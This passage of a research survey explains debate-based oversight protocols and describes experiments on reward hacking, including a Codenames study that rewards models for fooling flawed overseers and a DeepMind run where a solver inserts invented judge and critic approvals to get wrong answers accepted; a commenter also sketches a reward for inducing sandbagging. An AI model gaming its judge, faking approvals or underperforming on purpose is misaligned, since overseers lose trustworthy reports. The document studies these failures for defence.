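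A debater could not hide a flaw this way in the counting problem with the answers 47 and 53, because a critic can read every line of the solution. Good results on short mathematics problems are therefore weak evidence that debate would withstand obfuscation in long arguments.

### Writing out the whole argument

One way to prevent obfuscation is to make the solver write out every step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the judge then needs to check only the step that the critic disputes. They call this debate "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs little more computing than it would take to work through the argument, and the number of human judgments does not grow with the argument's length. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, because every step is written out and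 the debaters can predict how a person would judge it.

People sometimes disagree about a step, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, a solver reviewing the literature on whether caffeine helps students learn excludes a study as methodologically flawed. The solver must estimate how likely a human rater is to agree, say 75%. If the critic disputes that estimate, several raters judge the study, and the solver wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

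This version works only if small changes in human judgment have a limited effect on the conclusion. If the probability of each judgment shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by at most Kδ, for some number K. The number of human judgments needed grows with K², so longer arguments don't add to the judge's work if K stays fixed. But if K grows as fast as the square root of the number of steps, debate no longer reduces that work.

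Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) leave three difficulties open. Some computations may have no human-checkable argument short enough to write out. The debaters may be unable to predict human judgment as accurately as the proof requires. The protocol also allows for random disagreement among raters, but not for a judge who is consistently wrong about certain kinds of steps. A solver could learn to exploit that judge's errors, so the theorem doesn't guarantee resistance to judge hacking.

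### Making the solver find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a later protocol that does not require the full argument and changes who has to find the flaw. The solver, or prover, divides its claim into a few subclaims, and the critic, or estimator, only gives the probability that each is true. The solver then picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, says whether that probability is too high or too low, and divides the subclaim in turn. A human judges the last subclaim. In each round the solver earns a reward proportional to the error it correctly identified.

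Suppose there are ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither player knows which. The critic can give each a 90% chance of being true and still say that the whole claim is false, since one false subclaim is enough. Whichever subclaim the solver picks is probably true, so the critic's estimate is off by only 0.1. If the solver obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The solver therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw that it cannot find itself.

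But the critic can defeat some correct arguments in the same way, by casting a little doubt on every step. The protocol can reliably reward a correct argument only if the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing.

Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. A chain of ten steps that must all hold is more fragile because an error in any one step breaks it, so ρ is 10.

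The main theorem makes two promises about rewards, where d is the number of times the protocol divides a claim:

- An honest solver earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the critic does, if its argument is stable and it knows the answer to every subclaim.
- Against any solver, there is a critic that limits the average reward to P/ρ^(d+1) + η. P is the share of questions the solver answers correctly, and η is a margin that shrinks as the critic uses more computing.

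Together these limits make answering correctly the best strategy, but the rewards can be tiny. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the honest solver's guaranteed reward is 1/256, and η has to be even smaller for the second limit to be useful. The paper's bound on the critic's computation grows roughly as 8^q/η², where q is the number of subclaims per step. Halving η multiplies the bound by four, and each extra subclaim multiplies it by about eight, so the theorem is practical only if q stays small.

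When a correct argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) consider this erring on the side of safety because the limit on dishonest solvers does not depend on stability. Their July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability using conditional probabilities instead of each subclaim's separate probability.

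The proof shows that a suitable critic exists, but not that training would find it. It also doesn't establish how many real questions have stable arguments made of subclaims that the solver can answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that we should distrust arguments that depend precisely on many uncertain claims anyway. This is reasonable for a scientific review, but one wrong line can break a computer program or a mathematical proof. For code, they suggest that the solver supply enough tests that the overall case stays strong even if any one test is doubtful. The final human judgment must still be right, so the problem of a consistently mistaken judge remains.

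### From the game to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one in which debate training helps to make a system honest. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, their argument depends on a trusted reward signal and on further assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments. These can each be related to the game above:

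- For the reward signal to deserve trust, correct answers must keep higher scores than wrong ones after criticism.
- Training must converge on good play. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both models become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to a model that starts lying again.
- The solver must explore enough to try the honest answer, or training will have nothing to reinforce.
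- Obfuscated arguments must not let a dishonest solver win.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests whether debate makes a weak judge's verdicts more accurate on code and logic puzzles with known answers. This is only a narrow part of the assumption about the reward signal, and a positive result would leave the other three assumptions untested.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to how AI researchers use safety cases in general. Engineers in safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, but the paper argues that alignment safety cases focus on justifying a system after it has been built. Applying the older practice to debate would mean looking for possible judge failures before training starts and checking for them during training.

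### Measuring the advantage of truth

Researchers can estimate whether a protocol favours honesty without training a model on it. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for this purpose, because a judge can score well just by trusting a model that is usually right, as in open consultancy.

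Their benchmark has a model argue for the true answer in one run and for a false answer in another. It then compares how strongly the judge believes the model each time. The result is the agent score difference (ASD):

$$\text{ASD}=\log p_{\text{true}}-\log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here p_true is the probability the judge gives the true answer after the model argues for it, and p_false is the probability the judge gives the false answer after the model argues for that one. The two come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. In the researchers' example, the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, so the ASD is about 0.29. A positive ASD means the model scores higher when it argues for the true answer.

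The invented judge that accepted correct answers with probability 0.20 and wrong ones with 0.15 also scores 0.29, because the logarithmic formula depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. The researchers used a different version for their experiment, based on squared errors, which simplifies to 2(p_true − p_false). This version gives 0.4 for their example and 0.1 for the invented judge, so it better reflects how weak the invented judge's signal is.

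The researchers tried the benchmark on 100 grade-school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and versions of Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 as the arguing models. Some of the arguing models had a calculator, but the judge did not. Debate gave the truth a larger advantage than any other protocol tested. Letting the judge read one argument did no better than scoring the model by its agreement with the judge's unaided opinion. Consultancy, in which the judge could also question the model, did worse than either, and the researchers suspect that the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. More turns of debate made no significant difference.

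In debate, more persuasive models also gave the truth a larger advantage, which is encouraging if the trend continues as models improve. But the researchers only told models to argue for false answers, which they acknowledge assumes that current models can imitate dishonest behaviour reasonably well. Training would favour the wrong answers that best survive criticism, and the assigned ones may be much easier to refute. A positive ASD shows that honest answers score higher before training begins, but training may still produce a dishonest answer that scores higher.

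### Retraining the judge

In all these protocols the judge stays fixed while the other models learn. Prover-verifier games, which Kirchner and colleagues (2024) applied to language models, retrain the judge as well. They train a solver to write solutions that a small verifier can evaluate, and update the verifier in repeated rounds. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that these games are adversarial like debate but have no second model arguing before the judge, and that they aim for readable reasoning rather than true conclusions.

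Retraining the judge could remove a weakness after the solver has found it. In the notation above, retraining changes J itself instead of adding a critique to it. But correcting the judge's mistakes requires knowing which solutions are right. Irving and colleagues kept their digit classifier fixed because training it together with the players would have assumed knowledge of the truth, which debate is meant to do without.

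## A word-game test with faulty overseers and a reward for fooling them

Whether a critic can make up for a judge's mistakes depends on what kind they are. People and language models make many kinds at once, so experiments with them can rarely isolate one kind. The word game in *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* avoids this problem because its overseers are short programs, and each faulty one has a single known flaw. The researchers trained models against these overseers, with and without an extra reward for fooling them.

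Yoav, Juan V, julianjm and deus_ex_maki posted the study on LessWrong, an online forum, on 20 April 2025. Yoav is probably Yoav Tzfati, whose staff biography at the Institute for Security and Technology describes the same kind of work under the same mentor, Julian Michael.

### The game and its overseers

In the party game Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to some words on the table and away from others. In the simplified version, each game has six good words and four bad ones. The solver, a version of Meta's small open model Llama 2 7B (released in 2023), gives a single clue.

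The guessing partner is an embedding model, a program that turns each word into a list of numbers so that words with related uses get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how alike two lists are, with a maximum of 1. The guesser picks words in order of their cosine similarity to the clue and stops when it picks a bad one. The true score is the number of good words it picks. Because the guesser never changes, the researchers could generate as many games as they liked and compute the true score of any clue exactly.

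An overseer can ask the embedding model which of two words is closer to the clue. The robust overseer finds the bad word closest to the clue, then counts the good words that are closer still, which gives exactly the true score. The other overseers each have one flaw:

- The lazy overseer skips two of the six good words.
- The negligent overseer skips two of the four bad words. A "weak negligent" version skips only one.
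- The biased overseer looks at every word but halves the similarity of two of the bad words.

The researchers compare these flaws to those of a person reviewing draft legislation. A lazy reviewer doesn't think through all the benefits, and a negligent one misses a harmful detail. A biased reviewer may read everything and still underrate a drawback, perhaps because they are attached to one part of the draft.

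### One game worked by hand

Suppose the solver gives the clue "ocean" and the embedding model produces these (invented) similarities.

| Word | Type | Similarity to "ocean" |
|---|---|---|
| wave | good | 0.72 |
| ship | good | 0.66 |
| shark | bad | 0.61 |
| whale | good | 0.58 |
| sand | good | 0.49 |
| storm | bad | 0.44 |
| island | good | 0.40 |
| doctor | bad | 0.15 |
| piano | good | 0.12 |
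| tax | bad | 0.08 |

The guesser picks "wave", "ship" and then "shark", so the true score is 2. A negligent overseer that skips "shark" and "doctor" takes "storm" to be the closest bad word, so it counts "wave", "ship", "whale" and "sand" as closer and gives 4. A biased overseer that halves the similarity of the same two words puts "shark" at 0.305, below "storm", and also gives 4. A lazy overseer that skips "ship" and "piano" notices "shark" but counts only "wave" and gives 1.

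If another clue had a true score of 3 and the negligent overseer scored it correctly, training would still favour "ocean", which earns 4. Laziness, by contrast, makes the overseer miss some of the solver's successes. This can distort training, but it never makes a clue look better than it is.

### Which flaws each protocol removes

In direct judging, which the study calls the base protocol, the overseer estimates the score as above. In consultancy, the solver also lists the words it is aiming at, such as "wave, ship, whale, sand". The overseer accepts the list if it finds that the guesser would reach all of these words before any bad word. The only good words it has to check are the listed ones, so its tendency to skip good words no longer matters. But it still has to find the closest bad word, so the negligent overseer misses "shark" and accepts a list that the robust overseer would reject.

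In the critique protocol, the researchers train a critic alongside the solver. The critic gives three critiques, each claiming that the guesser would pick a certain bad word before a certain target. "Shark before whale" is a valid critique of the list above, because 0.61 is more than 0.58. The overseer rejects the list if any critique is valid. It doesn't have to search the bad words, so negligence no longer matters either.

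The biased overseer makes the comparison that the critique calls for but gets it wrong. It compares 0.305 for "shark" with 0.58 for "whale" and dismisses a valid critique. The false list keeps its high score even after the best possible criticism, so the max-min condition for honest answers fails.

| Flaw | Direct judging | Consultancy | Critique protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy | remains | removed | removed |
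| Negligent | remains | remains | removed |
| Biased | remains | remains | remains |

The researchers suggest that several overseers could help if their biases differed. If the overseers share a bias, though, the protocol would have to give the models a reason to correct it, and the researchers doubt this is feasible. In the legislation example, AI could read the draft and predict its effects for the reviewer, who would still decide whether those effects meet the goal.

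This pattern follows from the code and is not an empirical finding. Under consultancy, the lazy overseer performs the same operations as the robust one, so with the same random seed the two training runs are identical. The researchers confirmed this by starting the duplicate runs and stopping them once the first few steps matched. A person who skims long documents might also skim a critique, so the table can't show how much critiques would help a negligent human. The empirical part of the study concerns what the models learned, especially where a flaw remained.

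### Turning a verdict into a reward

Consultancy and critiques end with the overseer saying yes or no, which the researchers had to turn into a score. They first gave the solver one point per target if the overseer accepted the list and no points otherwise. The solver became so cautious that it named only one target per game.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose the solver has listed n targets, and p is the probability that one more would be correct if the others are. Adding it raises the possible reward from n to n + 1 but multiplies the chance of acceptance by p, so it pays only if

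$$p>\frac{n}{n+1}$$

The second target has to be at least 50% likely to be correct, the third 67% and the sixth 83%. If each target instead multiplies the reward by a fixed factor b, adding one raises the expected reward whenever its probability p of being correct exceeds 1/b, however long the list already is. The researchers used this exponential reward. They adjusted b for each training batch, using the average number of targets, so that the solver would not gain merely by listing more or fewer words.

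Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned each model on random outputs in the right format, because examples from a capable model might have biased it or narrowed the range of clues it tried. Clues drawn from a Scrabble dictionary made learning very slow, so they collected 3,587 clue words from early training runs and sampled from those regardless of the game. The solver therefore started with useful clue words but had not been trained to match them to particular games.

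### Learning with a robust overseer

When there was no flaw to exploit, direct judging produced the best solver. The solver's true score on 4,096 new games was 3.29 with direct judging, 3.11 with consultancy and 2.95 with critiques. Direct judging also needed fewer training steps to reach a score of 2.7, about 50 compared with about 200 for consultancy and 300 for critiques. The researchers ran direct judging for 336 steps and the other protocols for 672. Each critique step used about twice as much computing as a consultancy step because it trained two models.

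The other protocols made up for some of this by giving the overseer less to do. Direct judging used an average of 8.96 comparisons per clue, because finding the closest of four bad words takes three comparisons and checking the good words against it takes six more. Consultancy used 4.52 and critiques 2.25. Over all of training, direct judging and consultancy used about the same number of comparisons, and critiques used about half as many.

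For the same number of comparisons, the solver improved fastest under critiques at first, but direct judging soon overtook them. The researchers expect critiques to look relatively better in larger games. With 60 good words and 40 bad ones, a direct overseer would need about 99 comparisons per clue, while an overseer checking three critiques would need at most three. But the critic would have the harder job of finding a valid objection among as many as 2,400 pairs of words.

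### A reward for fooling the overseer

A single successful training run may depend on a lucky choice of settings, and a different model might have found a flaw that this one missed. The researchers therefore made the test harder, using an idea from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They rewarded the solver for outputs that the faulty overseer rates higher than a flawless one would, which they call an adversarial incentive. If a protocol still works under this incentive, that is better evidence that it is robust. Other researchers have tried to make the test harder by prompting models to work against the task.

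Let R_o be the reward from the overseer used in training and R_r the reward from a reference overseer with no flaws. The researchers wanted the total reward to be unchanged whenever the two agree, because an earlier version without this property had made training worse even with a robust overseer. A weighted sum of the two rewards has this property only if it takes the form

$$R=R_o+k\,(R_o-R_r)$$

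where k is zero without the incentive and increases with its strength, α. This equation is a reconstruction from the properties that the researchers describe, and the relation between k and α is uncertain. The simplest possibility is k = α.

In the "ocean" game, direct judging by the negligent overseer gives R_o = 4 and R_r = 2, so the solver receives 4 + 2k. If the solver instead gave a clue that this overseer also scored at 4 but that led the guesser straight to a bad word, it would receive 4 + 4k. Without the incentive, both clues would earn 4. With it, the solver earns more by making the clue worse in ways the overseer cannot detect.

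For the critique protocol, the reference is a robust consultancy overseer, which ignores the critiques and checks the list itself. So the solver can also earn the extra reward with lists whose faults the critic misses, even if the overseer has no flaw. With the other two protocols, the incentive has no effect when the overseer is robust, because the two rewards are always equal.

### Results with and without the incentive

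The arrows in the table show the change from α = 0 to α = 0.75. Accuracy is how often the overseer evaluated the solver's output correctly.

| Protocol | Overseer | True score | Overseer's score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judging | Robust | 3.29 | 3.29 | 100% |
| Direct judging | Lazy | 3.06 → 2.71 | 2.40 → 2.30 | 49% → 66% |
| Direct judging | Negligent | 2.78 → 1.73 | 4.22 → 4.00 | 43% → 25% |
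| Direct judging | Biased | 2.69 → 1.46 | 4.26 → 3.94 | 41% → 22% |
| Consultancy | Robust or lazy | 3.11 | 1.46 | 100% |
| Consultancy | Negligent | 2.70 → 2.35 | 2.10 → 2.04 | 71% → 67% |
| Consultancy | Biased | 2.76 → 2.38 | 2.14 → 2.12 | 71% → 65% |
| Critiques | Robust, lazy or negligent | 2.95 → 2.87 | 0.78 → 0.80 | 91% → 91% |
| Critiques | Biased | 2.60 → 2.40 | 1.90 → 2.12 | 72% → 65% |

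The overseer's scores can be compared only within a protocol. In consultancy and critiques, the score is the number of listed targets if the overseer accepts the list and zero otherwise, so it can be far below the true score even when every verdict is right.

With a negligent overseer, the incentive lowered the true score by 38% under direct judging, 13% under consultancy and 3% under critiques. Under direct judging, the overseer's score fell by only about 5%, so someone who watched only that score would have seen little sign of the damage. The lazy overseer, which tends to score clues too low, became more accurate with the incentive because the solver gave worse clues that deserved lower scores.

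The 3% fall under critiques is too small to interpret with confidence. Each row comes from a single training run at each strength, and the researchers suggest that randomness may explain why the overseer's score rose slightly while the true score fell. The "negligent" label also makes no difference in that row, because the negligent and robust overseers are identical under the critique protocol.

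The biased overseer gives a better test of whether critiques discourage hacking in some further way, because its flaw remains under every protocol. The true score fell by 46% under direct judging, 14% under consultancy and 8% under critiques. The researchers take such differences as evidence that hacking is harder to elicit under consultancy and critiques. They say that longer training might have led to more hacking under those two protocols, and that none of their runs seemed to have fully converged. The solver learned the game itself more slowly under these protocols, so it may have learned to hack more slowly too.

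Another set of runs varied α, the strength of the incentive. Under direct judging, α = 0.375 lowered the true score by about 0.65 and the overseer's score by about 0.05. Under consultancy, α = 0.75 lowered the true score by only about 0.3 and the overseer's score again by about 0.05. However, the direct overseer skipped one bad word and the consultancy overseer skipped two, because skipping one had no visible effect in consultancy. Consultancy therefore held up better despite a worse overseer and a stronger incentive, but these differences mean that the two drops in true score can't be used to calculate how many times more robust it is.

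Training followed a similar pattern wherever a flaw remained. The true score levelled off without the incentive while the overseer's score kept rising, but with the incentive the true score rose at first and then fell. The researchers connect this to an earlier post, *Best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning*, which selected mathematical reasoning using a reward that imitated a weaker model's judgment and slightly favoured worse reasoning. In that post, the share of correct reasoning could fall without the weaker model rating the solutions any lower.

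### What the solver learned to write

The solver's clues under direct judging suited the embedding model but looked strange to the researchers. The clues became easier for people to understand under consultancy, perhaps because the solver had to say which words it was targeting.

Under critiques, the solver learned to list either all six good words or none. The researchers explain that a longer list makes a critic less likely to find a valid objection by chance. Suppose only one pairing of a bad word with a target makes a valid critique. With one target there are four possible pairings, so three different guesses find the valid one 75% of the time. With six targets there are 24 pairings, so three guesses find it 12.5% of the time. When the solver had no clue that could plausibly cover six words, it earned more by listing none.

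This makes the 91% accuracy less impressive. If every list had either six targets or none, a score of 0.78 means the overseer accepted a six-word list in 13% of games. The reference overseer scored 0.24, so it would have accepted such a list in only 4%. The 9-point difference matches the 9% of verdicts that were wrong. By this estimate, about 70% of the six-word lists the overseer accepted should have failed, and the critic had missed the fault. The overseer was right in most games because it usually had an obviously false list to reject or no list to assess.

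The true score still stayed close to 2.9 because it depends only on the clue. A clue that leads the guesser to four of the six words is useful even if the list that comes with it is false. False lists might not matter to a developer who keeps only the solver's answer after training, but a developer who also wants the solver to explain its answer could not rely on them.

### Comparison with a search that knows the score

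Before training any models, the researchers built a best-of-N "oracle" to estimate how much hacking was possible. For each game, it samples N clues at random from the same vocabulary, finds the most rewarding targets and critiques for each, and chooses the clue with the highest reward. It doesn't learn between games. Its true scores were closest on average to the trained solvers' scores when N was 8.

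| Protocol | Overseer | Trained solver, true score | Oracle, true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judging | Robust | 3.29 | 3.09 |
| Direct judging | Lazy | 3.06 → 2.71 | 2.85 → 1.58 |
| Direct judging | Negligent | 2.78 → 1.73 | 2.16 → 1.12 |
| Direct judging | Biased | 2.69 → 1.46 | 2.24 → 1.16 |
| Consultancy | Negligent | 2.70 → 2.35 | 2.16 → 1.09 |
| Consultancy | Biased | 2.76 → 2.38 | 2.20 → 1.13 |
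| Critiques | Robust, lazy or negligent | 2.95 → 2.87 | 3.07 → 3.07 |
| Critiques | Biased | 2.60 → 2.40 | 2.25 → 1.16 |

For the oracle, a protocol either removed a flaw or gave no protection from it. With the biased overseer and the incentive, the oracle's true score was 1.16 under direct judging, 1.13 under consultancy and 1.16 under critiques. Consultancy and critiques seemed to protect trained solvers, but that protection disappears when a search can find the best hack directly. This suggests that the protocols made the remaining flaws harder for a solver to learn to exploit, but no less exploitable once found. A more capable solver, or longer training, could remove much of their advantage.

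The oracle also gives some information about k. With the lazy overseer and α = 0.75, it chose clues with an average overseer's score of 1.56 and a true score of 1.58. Selecting for the overseer's score alone had given 2.18 and 2.85. A search that maximises R would end up with the first pair only if

$$1.56-0.02k\;\ge\;2.18-0.67k$$

which requires k to be at least about 0.95. So k was probably larger than α. A formula with k = α/(1 − α) would fit, since it gives k = 3 at this strength.

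The oracle was much more sensitive to the incentive than the trained solver. One possible reason is that language models are biased towards the intended goal. Llama 2 was pretrained on a great deal of ordinary text, and avoiding all the words that count as bad in the game is a simpler rule than avoiding only the ones the overseer checks. If so, solvers might resist hacking even under a flawed overseer.

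The researchers think another explanation is likely: the oracle exploits noise in the embedding model. Two words can have a high similarity for no reason that a person or another model would recognise. The oracle measures the similarities in each game before it chooses, so it can use these accidental ones. The solver has to predict similarities from the words alone, so it can learn only those that follow some pattern.

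The numbers for direct judging support the second explanation more than the first. The incentive lowered the solver's true score by 1.05 and the oracle's by 1.04 with the negligent overseer, and by 1.23 and 1.08 with the biased overseer. A solver with a strong preference for the intended goal should have lost less than the oracle in both cases. The actual solver lost much less than the oracle only with the lazy overseer and in the assisted protocols, where it also had to learn which targets to list.

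Without the incentive, the solver had a higher true score than the oracle under the negligent overseer (2.78 against 2.16), though their overseer's scores were almost the same (4.22 and 4.16). The solver could gain this advantage without preferring the real task, by learning to give clues very close to several good words. Those words will often be closer to the clue than any of the four bad words, including the two that the overseer skips. The oracle chooses from eight random clues, and some of them score well only because the two bad words that count happen to be far away.

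Two experiments could distinguish these explanations. Researchers could score the same clues with a second embedding model, since hacks that depend on noise in the first model should mostly stop working. To test for a bias towards the goal, they could train one solver on games that label the skipped words "bad" and another on games that label them "neutral". The rewards would be identical, so if the first solver avoided those words more often, it would be following the stated task beyond what the reward required.

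### Critiques that cannot mislead

A commenter on the study objected that a critique in this game can never be too convincing. The strongest critique always names the bad word closest to the clue, which is the word that determines the true score. If the solver lists only "wave" and "ship", the critic can claim "shark before ship", but the overseer compares 0.61 with 0.66 and dismisses the claim. The commenter thought this partly explained why the incentive had so little effect under critiques.

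With a robust overseer, a correct list always survives criticism, and the protocol can fail only when the critic misses a fault. Spurious critiques are therefore not a problem in this game. The commenter suggested introducing them by mixing neutral words with the bad ones and giving the overseer a limited budget for finding out which are which. A critic could then object that "harbour" comes before "ship" even though "harbour" is harmless, and an overseer that had used up its budget might reject a good list.

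Yoav replied that the biased overseer may already cover this case, since a critique is too strong if the overseer overestimates how similar a bad word is to the clue. But the biased overseer in *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* halves similarities, which can make a valid critique like "shark before whale" fail but can't make "shark before ship" succeed. To test the commenter's case, the researchers would have to multiply some bad words' similarities by more than 1. At a factor of 1.5, the similarity of "shark" would rise to 0.92 and the overseer would reject the correct list.

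The commenter also distinguished two purposes for an adversarial test. One is to find and repair opportunities for reward hacking, which was the aim here. The other is to learn whether a protocol can detect and eliminate sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. For that purpose, the commenter proposed a reward along the lines of

$$-R_r+\lambda\min(0,\;R_o-\bar R_o)$$

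where $\bar R_o$ is a minimum score from the overseer and λ sets the penalty for falling below it. Once the solver reaches the minimum, it gains only by doing the task worse. The commenter would set the minimum so that ordinary training, resumed without the adversarial reward, would not restore normal performance. An adversarial consultant should then exploit even the lazy overseer, which the original incentive gave it no reason to do. Yoav had not considered this use and was unsure how the reward would work in detail. He thought that catching sandbagging would require an example of the same base model doing better.

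## Training a solver and a critic together against a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the judge in their Google DeepMind experiment. A critique could mislead this judge as well as help it, unlike the flawless overseer in the word game. Under direct judging, the solver learned to fool the judge and became less accurate. When a critic replied to each solution, the solver's accuracy peaked about two percentage points higher and then held steady. But the solver also learned more slowly in the debate runs, and the experiment does not fully separate the critic's effect from that of slower learning.

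### The problems and the models

The problems came from a private collection that resembles the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. Each has a reference answer, so a program can check whether a solution is correct. The researchers trained the model on a random half of the problems and kept the other half for validation. The results below are for the validation half.

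The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose parameters stayed frozen. The judge got 66.7% of the validation problems right when it solved them itself. The solver started slightly below this level and soon passed it during training.

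Kenton and colleagues intend this as a stand-in for one generation of models scoring the next, but they acknowledge that their judge and solver have similar architectures and training data. People supervising a far more capable AI may make different kinds of mistakes than Flash Lite makes when judging Flash.

### How one training step works

A single model plays both the solver and the critic, with a different prompt for each role. As the solver, it reasons in a hidden section and then writes a visible solution with a marked final answer. As the critic, it reads the problem and the visible solution, also reasons in a hidden section, and then writes a short critique. The judge decides whether the solver's final answer is correct without seeing the hidden reasoning from either role.

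The judge gives eight independent verdicts on each exchange. The solver's reward, r, is the fraction of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. If six of the eight favour the solver, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Averaging makes the reward less noisy. If the judge accepts a solution with probability 0.75, the standard deviation is about 0.43 for one verdict and about 0.15 for the average of eight. Averaging doesn't correct consistent errors, so a wrong solution that fools the judge every time still gets the full reward.

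Each run limited the critic's visible text to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty proportional to any excess. The researchers added the limit because critics without one had come to dominate the game by fooling the judge. The solution had no word limit. A player that failed to separate its hidden reasoning from its visible response received a total reward of −1, and a solver that gave no marked final answer also received a negative reward.

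A method called "prefix-then-diverge" trains both roles at once. For each problem, the program picks one turn at random. It samples any earlier turns once and holds them fixed, then samples several versions of the chosen turn. The exchange continues to the end from each version, and each completed exchange gets its own eight verdicts. Only the chosen turn contributes to the update.

The earlier counting problem, with the right answer 47 and the wrong answer 53, can illustrate this. The votes here are invented.

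| Turn in training | Solution | Critique | Votes for the solver | Reward for the turn in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver's | 47 | Claims that a multiple is missing | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |
| Solver's | 53 | Six numbers counted twice | 1 of 8 | 0.125 |
| Critic's | 53 (fixed) | Six numbers counted twice | 1 of 8 | 0.875 |
| Critic's | 53 (fixed) | Explanation too brief | 5 of 8 | 0.375 |

When the program picks the solver's turn, 47 gets a higher reward than 53. When it picks the critic's turn, all the critiques respond to the same solution, so differences in reward come from the critiques and noise in the verdicts. The researchers used a proprietary update rule, but any standard rule would make the higher-scoring version in each pair more probable. The program picks each turn equally often, so only about half of every batch trains the solver.

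The judge is instructed to rule on the final answer rather than the reasoning, which makes its job harder than it needs to be. When a critic exposes a faulty step, the answer might still be right, and the judge may have to solve the problem itself to find out. In the theoretical protocols of Irving, Brown-Cohen and their colleagues, the judge only has to settle the point in dispute. Kenton and colleagues accept that their version loses some of that advantage.

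### Direct judging

The baseline used the same solver and judge without a critic, in three runs that differed only in their random seed. The judge's prompt included an instruction to ignore persuasive language. Even so, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked early and then fell, and the judge's MCC declined steadily.

A short formula shows what must have happened to the verdicts. Let p be the solver's accuracy, T the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts, and F the share of wrong ones that it accepts. Leaving formatting penalties aside, the average reward is

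$$pT+(1-p)F$$

A fall in p lowers this sum as long as the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. If the sum rises anyway, the judge must have become more lenient, and the decline in MCC shows that the extra solutions it accepted were not mainly correct. The changing mix of correct and wrong solutions probably doesn't explain that decline, because accuracy fell from a peak of about 73%, and a more even mix would by itself tend to raise MCC.

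The most conspicuous change was that the solver began adding comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic and approved of the reasoning. About 90% of solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by the 60% mark. The solver also adopted an authoritative tone, took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared the problem flawed.

One example from the second half of training concerns a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. Nine letters arrive in numerical order during the day, and at lunch we learn only that letter 8 has been typed. The problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the letters that remain. The solver reasoned that each of the first seven letters is either still on the pile or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and it assumed that letter 9 always comes next. But letter 9 may already have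 been typed, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, so the correct total is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2)=704$$

After its argument, the solver made up approvals from a critic and the judge, and the real judge accepted its wrong answer of 128. A critic could have exposed the mistake by pointing out that letter 9 need not arrive right after lunch.

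The judge's work also deteriorated. The visible part of its responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it increasingly repeated the solver's steps instead of checking them. Since the judge's parameters never changed, the solutions it was reading must have caused this.

The Gemini solver learned to write text aimed at the judge, which is easier to spot than the ordinary wrong solutions that Wang's much smaller solvers had used to fool their judges. A developer without an answer key could notice that 90% of solutions contain invented approvals, and could delete or penalise them. Kenton and colleagues do not report a baseline with such a filter. It might have helped only briefly, since solvers in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* sometimes moved from one loophole to another, but it would have taken little work to compare with debate.

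Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post on the experiment that a single model trained on the judge's rewards learned to hack the judge in every setup they tried. They suspect that a model trained strongly against any fixed source of reward will eventually find flaws in that source, however intelligent the judge is, unless something else in the training prevents it.

### Adding a critic

With a critic, the solver's reward rose less and judge MCC stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy took more steps to peak, but the peak was slightly higher, and accuracy then levelled off instead of falling.

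| Training | Peak accuracy on validation problems | Lower end of 95% interval | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judging | 0.7263 | 0.7174 | 3 |
| Debate (solution and critique) | 0.7474 | 0.7369 | 4 |
| RLVR | 0.7730 | 0.7585 | 1 |

RLVR serves as the approximate upper bound. Debate recovered this share of the gap between direct judging and RLVR:

$$\frac{0.7474-0.7263}{0.7730-0.7263}=\frac{0.0211}{0.0467}\approx 0.45$$

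The 45% amounts to only about two more correct answers per hundred problems. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important. Without an answer key, a developer cannot tell when the solver's accuracy has peaked under direct judging. A developer who kept training would end up with a worse solver under direct judging, but not under debate.

Late in the debate runs, the solver still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but the researchers did not see the impersonation and other tactics that appeared in the baseline. The critic learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped or failed to justify. It also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, but this seldom swayed a majority of the judge's verdicts.

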